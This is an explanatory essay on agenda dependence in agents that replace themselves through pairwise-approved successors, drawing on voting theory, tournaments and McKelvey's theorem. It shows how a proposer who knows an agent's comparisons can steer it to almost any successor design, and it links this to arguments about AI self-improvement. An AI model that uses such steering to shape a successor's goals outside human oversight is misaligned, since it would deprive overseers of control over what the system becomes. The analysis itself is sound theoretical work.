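# Agenda dependence when an agent replaces itself through pairwise-approved successors

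## What does it mean for an agent to replace itself one approved successor at a time?

A decision procedure is agenda-dependent when its outcome depends on which alternatives come up, and in what order, as well as on what the deciders want. Theorists have studied agenda dependence mostly in committees that vote on two proposals at a time. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that such votes can usually lead a committee from almost any policy to almost any other. A single agent that can redesign itself could be in a similar position. Suppose an AI system compares its present design with a proposed one, switches if it prefers the proposal, and then considers the next. If its preferences do not form a single ranking, its final design may depend as much on the proposals as on the original system.

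An agent here is anything that has preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a committee or a program. Its *successor* is the agent that results when it rewrites itself or builds a replacement and hands over to it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of the environment it acts on, and has versatile enough means of acting, could in principle modify itself, for example by changing its own source code.

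### Preferences, rankings and cycles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, of the form "the agent prefers X to Y". A strict preference excludes a tie, and an agent that finds two things equally good is indifferent between them. In symbols, y ≻ x means that the agent strictly prefers y to x, or "y beats x" for short. If y beats x, then x does not beat y.

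This definition does not require an agent's separate comparisons to fit into a single ranking. The agent can rank all its options, possibly with ties, if its preferences are complete (given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if z is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as x). It can also give each option a number, with higher numbers for options it prefers. This assignment is a utility function u, which represents the agent's preferences if y ≻ x exactly when u(y) > u(x). Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University state that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive and, as a formality, every option is at least as good as itself. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 2, 300. Preferences that a single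 ranking or utility function can represent are *coherent*.

A *cycle* is a closed chain of strict preferences. The shortest has three members: b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. No utility function fits it, because u(b) > u(a), u(c) > u(b) and u(a) > u(c) together imply u(a) > u(a). Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, wonders whether "preferences" is the right word for comparisons like these, since they do not amount to a view about which outcomes are better. She leans towards "decision criteria", meaning rules such as "given X and Y, choose X". An agent needs only such rules to replace itself step by step, whichever term we use.

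The best-known source of cycles is majority voting. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet described the problem in an essay of 1785, and three voters are enough to produce it:

| Voter | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | b | a |
| 2 | b | a | c |
| 3 | a | c | b |

Voters 1 and 2 prefer b to a, voters 1 and 3 prefer c to b, and voters 2 and 3 prefer a to c. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that there is therefore no Condorcet winner, an option that beats or at least ties with each of the others in a majority vote.

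A committee with these members still has to decide, and a common way is to vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) defines an agenda as a specified order in which the votes take place. For an agent that replaces itself, the *agenda* is the candidate designs that someone or something proposes, and their order. If the committee starts with a against b, b wins and then loses to c. If it starts with a against c, the final winner is b, and if it starts with b against c, the final winner is a. The option introduced last wins each time, so a chair can get a particular result by keeping that option until last.

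### The replacement procedure

The agent's version has the same structure, with one agent's comparisons in place of the majority's:

1. Hold a current design, x.
2. Receive one candidate, y.
3. Compare the two.
4. If y ≻ x, become y; otherwise remain x.
5. Go back to step 2.

*Pairwise approval*, which triggers a replacement in step 4, occurs when the agent compares its present design with one candidate and prefers the candidate. If the two tie, the agent keeps its present design. It never compares all the designs it might become to pick the best.

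Economists have studied this procedure in people who meet their options one after another. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) call it successive choice and describe a decision maker who stores one item in a register and overwrites it whenever a new item wins the comparison. In *List-rationalizable choice*, Yildiz (2016) describes a chooser with a single memory cell and notes that the procedure resembles the amendment procedure of Anglo-American legislatures, where the winner of one vote goes into the next.

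A shopper with a memory cell stays the same person while the product in the cell changes. When an agent becomes its candidate, the one making the comparisons changes too, and may judge the next proposal by new standards. This allows two models. With a *fixed judge*, every comparison uses the original agent's preferences, as in a committee whose members stay the same. With a *changing judge*, each successor evaluates the next candidate by its own preferences. The fixed judge is the simpler model, and it is enough to show the effects of a cycle.

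An agent with one ranking, say c over b over a, moves strictly up that ranking with every replacement. It therefore never returns to a design it has left, and among n designs it can replace itself at most n − 1 times. If every design comes up at some point, the agent accepts c when c comes up, whatever it was holding, and refuses everything else afterwards. The order of proposals affects which designs it passes through and how many steps it takes, but not the final design. Yildiz makes the same point about ordinary rational choice, that every list leads to the same item if the chooser's preferences are transitive.

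This immunity has limits. An agent cannot become its favourite design if nobody proposes it, so whoever chooses the candidates has some influence even over a perfectly coherent agent. And if two designs tie for the top, the agent keeps whichever is proposed first, although it loses nothing by its own standards.

A second agent differs from the first in only one comparison. It also prefers b to a and c to b, but it prefers a to c. The table compares the two agents for every starting design and every order in which the other two designs can arrive.

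| Starts as | Proposals in order | Agent with a ranking | Agent with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | becomes b, then c | becomes b, then c |
| a | c, b | becomes c, refuses b | refuses c, becomes b |
| b | a, c | refuses a, becomes c | refuses a, becomes c |
| b | c, a | becomes c, refuses a | becomes c, then a |
| c | a, b | refuses both | becomes a, then b |
| c | b, a | refuses both | refuses b, becomes a |

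The agent with a ranking ends as c in all six rows. The agent with a cycle ends as whichever design came last, just as the committee did, so each design is the endpoint in two rows. This agent has no favourite, because for each design there is another it would rather be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a cycle of this kind does not guide choice among the three options. The process also has no natural end. If the designs are proposed repeatedly in the order b, c, a, the agent approves each one and keeps replacing itself until the proposals stop.

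Rubinstein and Salant found a condition that separates the two agents exactly. A list is cut into two parts, and the agent chooses from each part and then between the two winners. The result always matches its choice from the whole list if and only if the agent maximises a ranking and breaks ties by taking either the first or the last of the tied items. This remains true if items may appear on the list more than once. The cyclic agent fails the test on the list a, b, c. It chooses c from the whole list, but if it first chooses c over b and then compares a with c, it stays with a.

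The endpoint can also depend on the agenda when the agent has a clear ranking of designs, with no cycle. Rubinstein and Salant describe a chooser who has a utility function but gives a bonus to whatever is already in the register. For a self-replacing agent, the bonus could represent the resources a rewrite uses or the danger it poses. Suppose designs a, b and c have utilities 0, 2 and 3, and a candidate wins only if it exceeds the current design by more than 1.5. Starting from a, the order b, c leads to b, because c is not enough of an improvement over b. The order c, b leads to c. Once the agent has seen every candidate, though, it cannot end more than 1.5 below the best of them. There is no such limit when preferences form a cycle, because there is no best design to measure the shortfall from.

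Human shoppers seem to show some attachment of this kind. In an experiment by Wendy Liu and Itamar Simonson, people saw ten products under a keep-or-replace rule. Rubinstein and Salant report that about 14% of those who went on to buy chose the first product and 18% the second. If buyers had favoured all ten positions equally, each would have had 10%.

### Reachable, likely, determinate

Three questions about such an agent are easy to confuse. One is which endpoints are *reachable*. A design y is reachable from x if some finite chain of approved replacements leads from x to y. In the three-design cycle, every design is reachable from every other. Reachability depends on which replacements the agent's comparisons permit, not on who proposes them or how long the chain is.

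How likely an agent is to end up with a reachable design depends on how candidates are proposed. Suppose the starting design is followed by ten candidates in a line, and the agent prefers each candidate to the design immediately before it but not to any earlier one. The tenth candidate is reachable through the other nine. If each candidate is proposed once, in random order, only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders leads to the tenth, because the agent rejects any candidate that comes too early and doesn't get another chance to accept it. But a proposer who knows the agent's preferences can make it end up with the tenth design with certainty by proposing the candidates in line order.

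The remaining question concerns *final goals*, the things an agent values for their own sake. If a chess program seeks processor time only in order to win, winning is its final goal. Final goals are *determinate* if facts about the agent itself settle what they are, regardless of the order or source of the proposals put to it. An agent's endpoint can depend on the agenda even when its final goals are determinate. Two designs can differ in speed and share every final goal, so an agent that moves back and forth between them changes nothing it cares about. The agent with the switching bonus ends in different places under different agendas, though its preferences are clear. The cyclic agent is a harder case because its three comparisons are definite but don't pick out one design as its aim. Whether it lacks determinate goals or has determinate goals that conflict requires further argument, since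 the table doesn't settle it.

### Why the endpoint matters for AI

Several arguments for catastrophic risk from AI rely on systems that revise themselves. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, summarises the standard account, which his title disputes: an AI that can improve itself does so, the improved version improves itself further, and the series ends in agents too capable for anyone to control. Omohundro (2008) claimed that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and that almost all of them would then protect those functions from change. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates the clarifying step with a chess player that we would also like to play checkers, and which has to decide how to weigh one game against the other. That decision produces a unified agent, but what it is unified around depends on the weights.

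It is uncertain how strongly anything pushes an AI system towards unified goals. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent with a cycle in its preferences would reform itself unprompted only if it could detect the cycle, stood to lose enough for the problem to be a priority, was moved by the prospect of loss to become coherent, and could alter its own preferences. On this view, the pressure exists but may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

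Grace thinks the pressure does tend to make systems more goal-directed, but says that where a creature ends up depends partly on which mechanisms detect its conflicts and how it resolves them. She doubts that there is a well-defined right way for an agent to correct its own incoherent preferences. Still, she guesses that reformed agents will mostly resemble their earlier selves, with less internal conflict. An agent that would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin. If she is right, many endpoints that are possible in principle would seldom result from an agent's own efforts to correct its preferences. Her guess is about reform in general, however, and it gives much less assurance when someone chooses the proposals to lead the agent to a particular endpoint.

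## Which endpoints can be reached when there are finitely many candidate successors?

Someone who wants to lead an agent to a particular successor first needs to know whether the agent can reach it. If there are finitely many candidates, the agent's pairwise comparisons determine the answer. We assume for now that the judge is fixed and that no two designs tie.

A *tournament* is a graph of such preferences, with one point for each design and exactly one arrow between each pair. Here each arrow points to the preferred design, which is the direction in which the agent would move (many authors draw the arrows the other way). Four designs make six pairs, and each arrow can point in two directions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tournaments.

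A chain of approved replacements is then a path along the arrows. Meyer and Brown describe repeated majority votes this way in *Statistical Mechanics of Voting*, partly because they are interested in autonomous machines that choose new states from a sequence of alternatives.

### The top cycle

In the terminology of Berchenko and Liu's *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (2026), a set of designs is dominating if each member beats every design outside the set. The full set of designs is dominating because nothing lies outside it. The *top cycle*, which Berchenko and Liu call the Smith set, is the smallest non-empty dominating set.

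There is only one smallest dominating set, because for any two dominating sets, one must contain the other. Otherwise there would be a design x in the first set only and a design y in the second only. Then x would beat y, because y is outside the first set, and y would beat x, because x is outside the second, which is impossible.

Once an agent reaches the top cycle, it never leaves. Every member of the cycle beats every outsider, so the agent refuses any outsider it is offered.

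Every member of the top cycle is also reachable from every starting point. To prove this, take a member y and let R be the set of all designs from which y is reachable, including y itself. Suppose some design z is not in R. No member of R can beat z, since an agent at z would then accept that member and could go on from there to y. There are no ties, so z beats every member of R. This holds for every design outside R, so those designs form a dominating set. Every dominating set contains the top cycle, so y must lie outside R, which contradicts the definition of R. R is therefore the whole list.

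A proposer who can choose any sequence of candidates can therefore bring the agent from any starting point to any member of the top cycle, but can never get it out of the cycle again. Offering every candidate once, in any order, is enough to leave the agent in the top cycle, because an agent outside the cycle accepts the first member it is offered and from then on refuses every candidate outside the cycle.

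The top cycle has either one member or at least three. It cannot have two, because one would beat the other and so form a smaller dominating set by itself. If there is one member, it is a Condorcet winner and a *self-approving successor*, meaning that the agent prefers no available candidate to it, so replacement stops there. For an agent with one ranking, the top cycle is always just its favourite candidate. If there are three or more members, each loses to some other member, so none is self-approving. A closed chain of arrows then runs through all the members, visiting each once, by a theorem Paul Camion published in 1959.

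### From c to d, against every criterion

The top cycle can include designs that look plainly inferior. Suppose an agent has three criteria, which rank four possible successors, from best to worst, as c d a b, a b c d and b c d a. The agent prefers one design to another if at least two criteria favour it. Then a beats b, b beats c and d, c beats a and d, and d beats a. All four designs are therefore in the top cycle, including d, even though every criterion ranks c above d.

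An agent that starts as c accepts b, then a, then d. The table lists the designs in that order and gives each one's rank on each criterion.

| Design held | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| b | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| a | 3rd | 1st | 4th |
| d | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |

Each replacement ranks one place higher than its predecessor on two criteria but drops from first place to last on the third. The agent only counts how many criteria favour the candidate, so two small improvements outweigh one large loss. After three replacements, there has been one such drop on each criterion, and the agent has become d, which ranks one place below c on all three. The agent would have refused d on all three criteria if it had been offered at the start.

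Meyer and Brown use the same rankings, with a and d swapped, as their example of a cycle through four alternatives. The lecture slides *Tournament Solutions* describe a general weakness of the top cycle, which is that it can be large enough to include an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative.

How the agent fares depends on the agenda. These are its endpoints if it starts as c and each of the other three designs comes up once.

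| Order of proposals | What the agent does | Ends as |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, d | refuses a, becomes b, refuses d | b |
| a, d, b | refuses a and d, becomes b | b |
| d, a, b | refuses d and a, becomes b | b |
| b, d, a | becomes b, refuses d, becomes a | a |
| d, b, a | refuses d, becomes b, then a | a |
| b, a, d | becomes b, then a, then d | d |

If all six orders are equally likely, the agent ends as b half the time, as a one time in three, and as d one time in six. It never ends as c, because it is replaced when b is proposed, the only candidate that beats c, and c is not among the proposals. If c can be proposed again, the agent can return to it from a or d, but not from b. The shortest cycle goes from c to b to a and back to c, which takes three approved replacements.

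Offering each candidate exactly once can also protect an agent from ending up as a design that is only one step away. Suppose the same agent starts as a and prefers d to a, so d is reachable in one replacement. If b, c and d are each offered once, no order leaves the agent as d, because c beats both a and d. If c comes before d, the agent leaves a for c, and nothing it can then become would accept d. If c comes after d, the agent leaves d for c, unless it has already left d for b. Reachability in general assumes a proposer who may stop early or offer a candidate again.

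### What holds for committees

Pairwise approval corresponds closely to the amendment procedure used in legislatures. Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*, characterised the alternatives that a chair can get a committee to select by arranging the agenda. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, restate his result for the amendment procedure. If members vote sincerely rather than strategically, an alternative can win under some agenda if and only if it belongs to the top cycle. A chair can also choose the first alternative, whereas an agent's starting design is given. In the example, c can therefore win a committee vote with the agenda b, a, d, c, but an agent that starts as c cannot end there after one round of the others.

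Bredereck and colleagues also show how to find a suitable agenda. The chair orders the members of the top cycle along the closed chain, so that each beats the one before it, and ends with the alternative he or she wants. Alternatives outside the top cycle can go anywhere in the order, since they lose to any member they meet. Once the majority results are known, the number of computing steps grows at most with the cube of the number of alternatives. A proposer who knows an agent's comparisons could therefore easily plan the sequence, even with thousands of candidates.

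Some other voting procedures give weaker protection. Under the successive procedure, common in continental European parliaments, members consider one alternative at a time and adopt it only if a majority ranks it above everything still to come. Miller showed that every member of the top cycle can win under this procedure too, but alternatives outside it sometimes can as well. In an example from Bredereck and colleagues, three voters rank the alternatives a b c, b a c and c a b, so a is the Condorcet winner because it beats both b and c. If a comes up first, it fails, because only one voter ranks it above both of the others. Then b beats c and wins. An agent that replaces itself by pairwise approval can't lose a Condorcet winner in this way, because it replaces its present design only with one that beats it.

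The example of c and d used majority rule over three criteria. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority rule can produce every possible pattern of pairwise results. For any tournament, some set of voters, each with a consistent ranking, has exactly those majorities.

The proof adds voters two at a time. To make x beat y, it adds one voter who ranks x first, y second and the remaining alternatives in some order, and another who ranks the remaining alternatives in the reverse order, then x, then y. Both voters prefer x to y, and they disagree about every other pair, so together they add two votes to x's margin over y and change no other margin. Repeating this for every pair yields the whole tournament. With m alternatives there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the construction uses m(m − 1) voters, or twelve for four alternatives.

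Far fewer are usually enough. Shelah's *What Majority Decisions Are Possible* recounts that Richard Stearns reduced the number to about m, and that Paul Erdős and Leo Moser then reduced it to the order of m/log m, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In practice, even fewer may be enough at moderate sizes. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) reports that when voters' rankings of up to 21 alternatives were sampled from several statistical models, no resulting tournament required more than five voters. An agent with a handful of criteria could thus have very disorderly overall comparisons, even if each criterion is a clean ranking.

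McGarvey's theorem also lets us apply results about committees to a single fixed judge. For this reason, Curello and Sinander (2020) work with an arbitrary tournament in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, and suggest reading it as the judgements of one inconsistent leader whose adviser steers him by choosing the order of comparisons. The mathematics is the same whether the arrows come from votes, criteria or one agent's unexplained preferences.

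### Cycles that do no harm

An agent can have cyclic preferences and still have only one possible final design. For example, it might prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, but prefer a fourth design, e, to all three. Once e comes up, the agent adopts it and rejects the others from then on, even though its preferences among a, b and c are still cyclic.

Every tournament has a layered structure of this kind. Bredereck and colleagues note that its alternatives can be divided into strictly ordered groups, some perhaps with a single member. Every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one, and within a group every alternative is reachable from every other. A self-replacing agent can move within its present group or up to a higher one, but never down. The highest group is the top cycle, so only cycles there can affect where an agent ends after it has seen every candidate. Cycles in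 lower groups can still delay the agent for as long as a proposer withholds every candidate from the higher groups.

This distinction matters for Meyer and Brown's claim that any cycle makes the process chaotic. They measure complexity by topological entropy, the rate at which the number of possible histories grows with the number of votes. It is zero for a ranking, 1 for a three-member cycle (the number of histories roughly doubles with each vote) and about 1.26 for the cycle through a, b, c and d. But adding e above a three-member cycle leaves the entropy at 1, even though every history in which e comes up for a vote now ends at e. Entropy measures how varied an agent's possible histories are, and they can vary widely even when they all end at the same successor.

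Whether a cycle is confined can depend on one comparison. In a strict ranking of 100 designs, reversing one of the 4,950 comparisons so that the worst design beats the best puts all 100 in the top cycle. The agent can then fall from first place to last in one replacement and climb back one place at a time. If the reversal instead makes the 60th design beat the 40th, the 21 designs from 40th to 60th form a cycle, and the agent still has a single favourite that it will keep once it finds it.

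### How often does the top cycle contain everything?

In the least structured case, an independent fair coin toss decides each comparison. With three designs, two of the eight possible tournaments are cycles. With four, the top cycle contains all the designs in 24 of the 64 tournaments. Of the other 40, 32 have one design that beats all the others (four choices of winner, and eight ways for the other three to compare), and eight have a three-member cycle whose members all beat the fourth design (four choices of loser, and two directions for the cycle).

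The proportion rises quickly with the number of designs. OEIS's *Number of strongly connected labeled tournaments on n nodes* gives 1,677,488 such tournaments on seven designs, out of 2,097,152, or about 80%. On ten designs the share is about 96%. Moon and Moser (1962), in *Almost All Tournaments Are Irreducible*, proved that the share tends to 1 as the number of designs n grows, with a shortfall close to n/2ⁿ⁻². Nearly all of this shortfall comes from two cases, one design beating all the others and one design losing to all the others, and each case has probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹. With 20 designs, the top cycle omits at least one design in only about one in 13,000 tournaments.

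The paths are usually short as well. Suppose an independent fair coin toss decides each comparison among 50 designs. An agent at x cannot reach y within two replacements only if x beats y and none of the other 48 designs both beats x and loses to y. Each of those designs does so with probability 1/4, so the chance of failure is ½ × (¾)⁴⁸. Multiplying this by the 2,450 ordered pairs gives an upper bound of less than one in 800 on the chance that any pair needs more than two replacements.

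Coin tosses are a poor model of preferences, since a good design should usually beat a bad one, but occasional upsets are enough to make a top cycle of every design likely in a large tournament. In *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, Saile and Suksompong (2018) let each comparison have its own odds, provided that the comparisons are independent and neither side's chance of winning falls below some minimum p. With n designs, the top cycle almost certainly contains all of them as n grows if p shrinks more slowly than 1/n, but this need not hold if p shrinks as fast as 1/n. If the strongest design's chance of losing to each of its n − 1 rivals is much less than 1/n, it probably beats them all and is alone in the top cycle. By their explicit bound, with 1,000 designs and at least a 2% chance of an upset in each comparison, the top cycle contains all 1,000 with probability above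 98%.

The assumption doing most of the work is independence. Real comparisons tend to share causes. If a beats b because it is faster, and b beats c because it is faster, then a is faster than c and will probably beat it too. Saile and Suksompong acknowledge that real tournaments often show this tendency. It already appears if an agent decides by majority among three criteria, each a random ranking, because every criterion is internally consistent. Meyer and Brown's counts allow a comparison with coin tosses:

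| | Coin tosses | Three random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Three designs, all in the top cycle | 25% | 5.6% |
| Four designs, all in the top cycle | 37.5% | 5.2% |

Three random rankings of four designs also produce a three-member cycle with one design outside it in 11.8% of cases. The outside design is as likely to beat all three members as to lose to all three, because reversing every ranking turns one arrangement into the other, so half of these cycles are harmless. Overall, one design beats all the others in eight cases out of nine.

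This protection weakens as the number of candidates grows. Berchenko and Liu prove that, for any fixed odd number of random rankings (at least three), the probability that the top cycle contains every candidate then tends to 1. Their work was partly motivated by small panels of people comparing many outputs of a language model, and an agent with a few criteria and many possible successors is in a similar position. The probability approaches 1 much more slowly than with coin tosses. With three rankings, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many candidates.

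Even random rankings leave out the most important structure, which is agreement between the rankings. According to Saile and Suksompong, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig tested eleven methods of picking the best alternatives on more realistic models and on empirical data, and most of the methods excluded far more alternatives than the theory for coin tosses suggests. Bredereck and colleagues found that in real voting data a chair could very rarely change the result by rearranging the agenda. These findings are reassuring for people who broadly agree and choose from a given list, but they are less applicable to an agent facing candidates that someone has designed to exploit disagreements between its criteria.

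Agreement about how the designs differ can rule out cycles, even when the criteria disagree about which design is best. Suppose all the designs lie on one line, say from cautious to bold, and each of three criteria has an ideal point and ranks designs lower the further they lie from it in either direction. The design that is best on the middle criterion then beats every other. It wins on the middle and boldest criteria against a more cautious rival, and on the middle and most cautious criteria against a bolder one. The same argument applies to any three designs, so no three can form a cycle, and a tournament without three-member cycles is a ranking. When designs vary along two or more dimensions, as in McKelvey's theorem, there is generally no such middle criterion.

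## What did McKelvey's theorem prove, and under what conditions?

McKelvey's theorem concerns committees that choose among infinitely many policies, which can differ in two or more respects. For example, budgets might differ in how much they spend on schools and how much on roads, so each budget is a point on a plane. In this *spatial model* of voting, each voter has an ideal point, the policy they like best. McKelvey first dealt with *Euclidean* preferences, where a voter prefers whichever of two policies is closer to their ideal point in a straight line, and is indifferent if the two are equally close. Policy y beats policy x if more than half of the voters prefer y to x.

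The perpendicular bisector of the segment from x to y then divides the voters' ideal points into two groups. Voters with ideal points on y's side vote for y, and those on x's side vote for x, so counting the points on each side gives the result.

McKelvey's theorem doesn't apply to choices along a single dimension, like those in the cautious-to-bold example. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the middle ideal point wins even if preferences are only *single-peaked*, meaning that each voter prefers the nearer of any two policies on the same side of their ideal point.

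### Plott's condition for an undefeated policy

In 1967, Charles Plott worked out when a policy can be undefeated in two or more dimensions. Miller (2014) gives the Euclidean version in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. Suppose the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal point. A policy x is undefeated if and only if x is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the ideal points in each pair lie on opposite sides of x, on a straight line through it. In that case x also beats every other policy, and the majority's preferences are the same as those of the voter at x.

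For example, put one voter at (0, 0) and four others at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Any move away from (0, 0) is worse for the central voter and for at least one member of each opposite pair, so at least three of the five oppose it.

The pairs have to line up exactly. If the voter at (0, −1) moves to (0.1, −1), the policy (0.05, 0.0025) beats (0, 0) by three votes to two, because it is nearer to the voters at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, −1). No other policy is undefeated either, because no other ideal point has the rest arranged in pairs around it. Saari's *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (1997) gives a similar five-voter example in which a small change in one voter's preferences leaves no undefeated policy.

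*Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended Plott's result to a continuous distribution of voters. Even in a large electorate, a policy is undefeated only if, for every range of directions, as many voters want to move it in those directions as in the opposite directions.

### The theorem of 1976

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) assumed that any point in a space of two or more dimensions is a possible policy, and that each voter's utility falls with Euclidean distance from the voter's ideal point. He proved that if no policy is undefeated, then for any two policies x and y there is a finite sequence of policies from x to y in which each policy after the first beats the one before it.

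Every policy is therefore reachable from every other, and the top cycle is the entire space. This includes Pareto-dominated policies, for which some alternative is better for at least one voter and worse for none. McKelvey also concluded that a chair who knows the members' preferences, and can count on them to vote accordingly, can design a series of votes that leads from the existing policy to any policy the chair wants.

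### A proof with three voters

A simple example has three voters whose ideal points are A (0, 0), B (1, 0) and C (0.5, 0.87), the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. Plott's condition fails because no corner lies between the other two.

Reflecting any policy in the straight line through A and B gives a point exactly as far from each of them as the original policy, because both lie on the line. A proposal slightly short of that point is nearer to both voters than the original policy is. A and B therefore outvote C, however much worse the proposal is for C. The same method works with the other two sides of the triangle.

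The table starts at (−0.25, 1.30) and reflects the policy across line AB, then BC, then CA. It ignores the tiny distance by which each proposal stops short of the exact reflection.

| Policy | Approved by | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.25, 1.30) | (start) | 1.32 | 1.80 | 0.87 |
| (−0.25, −1.30) | A and B | 1.32 | 1.80 | 2.29 |
| (2.75, 0.43) | B and C | 2.78 | 1.80 | 2.29 |
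| (−1.00, 2.60) | C and A | 2.78 | 3.28 | 2.29 |

Each vote moves the policy very slightly closer to two voters and between 1.4 and 1.5 units farther from the third. After three votes, all three voters are worse off than at the start. The agent in the last section went from c to d in much the same way.

The policy has now moved 1.5 side lengths, up and to the left. Another three votes move it the same distance in the same direction, to (−1.75, 3.90), and the proposer can repeat this indefinitely. From any starting point, six mirrorings in this order move the policy exactly three side lengths in that direction. (A policy that already lies on a mirror line is its own mirror image, so the proposer skips that vote.) Mirroring preserves distances, so it doesn't magnify the small shortfalls. If each proposal stops 0.0001 short, after a hundred votes the policy is at most 0.01 from where exact mirror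 images would have taken it.

Suppose the proposer wants to end at (10, 0), which is 10 from A, 9 from B and 9.54 from C. Six rounds of three votes take the policy to (−4.75, 9.09), where the distances are 10.26, 10.76 and 9.76. All three voters now prefer (10, 0), so the proposer offers it and wins the nineteenth vote unanimously. The same method reaches more distant targets in more rounds.

With a larger odd number of voters, *median lines* replace the triangle's sides. A median line has at most half of the ideal points on either side. Wherever the present policy is, a majority of voters therefore have ideal points on the line or beyond it, and they all prefer a proposal just short of the policy's mirror image to the policy itself.

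The remaining step is to show that the proposer can always move the policy outwards. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that meets every median line. If no policy is undefeated, the yolk's radius r is greater than zero and at least three median lines just touch it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) prove in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that, for any policy, at least one of these lines has the policy and the yolk's centre on the same side. Reflecting the policy in that line moves it farther from the centre. If the proposer chooses the best line each time, every reflection adds at least 4r² to the square of the distance, so the policy can go as far out as the proposer likes. Once it is far enough out, every voter prefers the target to it.

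In the five-voter example, moving one voter by a tenth of a unit was enough to make every policy reachable from every other. Miller points out that this change is more gradual than the theorem seems to imply, because when Plott's condition narrowly fails, the yolk is small and paths to remote policies need a great many votes.

### The generalisation of 1979

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, replaced the assumption that preferences depend on straight-line distance with much weaker ones. Voters need only have continuous utility functions, and no two voters' preferences may coincide within any small region. Virtually all policies then generally belong to a single cycle, so a path of majority votes leads from almost any policy to almost any other. The cycle can be smaller only if its boundary meets extremely restrictive conditions.

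The same paper extends the result from majority voting to any rule under which, however the voters split into two camps, exactly one of them can decide the outcome. Weighted voting satisfies this condition if ties are impossible. The result fails if one voter has more than half the total weight, because that voter decides every vote alone and no alternative can defeat their ideal point.

### Schofield's continuous paths

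People often cite the result as the McKelvey–Schofield theorem, but Norman Schofield studied a different kind of path. In the mirror-image proof, each proposal jumps from one side of a line to the other. In *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, Schofield (1978) looked for conditions under which policy can move along a continuous path, with a majority in favour at every point. He allowed any differentiable utility functions, meaning those with a definite slope everywhere.

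Miller warns against conflating the two theorems, since they can have opposite implications. In the triangle example, A and B both favour moving the policy straight towards the line through their ideal points. Once it reaches that line, moving further in the same direction takes it away from both ideal points, so A and B no longer support the move. According to Miller, this essentially confines a continuous path in two dimensions to the Pareto set, the policies that are not Pareto-dominated, which here is the triangle and its interior. The route to (10, 0) exists only because proposals can jump from one policy to another without passing through those in between.

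### How many dimensions, and how many voters?

McKelvey's 1976 theorem assumes that no policy is undefeated. How often this is true depends on the number of dimensions and voters. Schofield, and later McKelvey and Schofield, tried to calculate the number of dimensions above which almost all preferences leave no undefeated policy. Banks (1995) showed in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model* that their proofs were incorrect, and worked out the dimensions that their method implies. Saari then derived the exact values using a different method. These corrections don't affect the 1976 theorem, because they concern only how often its assumption is true.

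Saari's formula applies to any rule under which a proposal needs q of n votes to win. With Euclidean preferences in k dimensions, a voter's ideal point can be undefeated, and remain so after any sufficiently small change in the voters' ideal points, if and only if k ≤ 2q − n. Under simple majority rule, 2q − n is 1 for odd n and 2 for even n. The table combines this result with his results for undefeated policies that are nobody's ideal point.

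| Dimensions | Odd number of voters (3 or more) | Even number of voters (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| One | The middle ideal point is undefeated | Everything between the two middle ideal points is undefeated |
| Two | Almost never an undefeated policy | Depends on where the voters are |
| Three or more | Almost never an undefeated policy | Almost never an undefeated policy |

"Almost never" allows for exceptions such as Plott's arrangement, but a tiny change in one ideal point can destroy them.

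Four voters on a plane always have an undefeated policy if no three of their ideal points lie on a line and a proposal needs three votes to pass. If the ideal points form a convex quadrilateral, the point where its diagonals cross is undefeated. No move from there brings the policy nearer to both ends of a diagonal, so at most two voters gain. Otherwise, one voter's ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and that point is undefeated. The voter inside opposes any move from it, and no move brings the policy nearer to all three corners.

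With six voters, whether an undefeated point survives small changes in their positions depends on how they are arranged. If one voter is in the middle and the other five are evenly spaced around a circle, the middle voter's ideal point is undefeated and stays so after small changes. If the six are at the corners of a regular hexagon, its centre is undefeated only while the three long diagonals meet there. Shifting one corner usually moves a diagonal off the centre, and McKelvey's theorem then applies.

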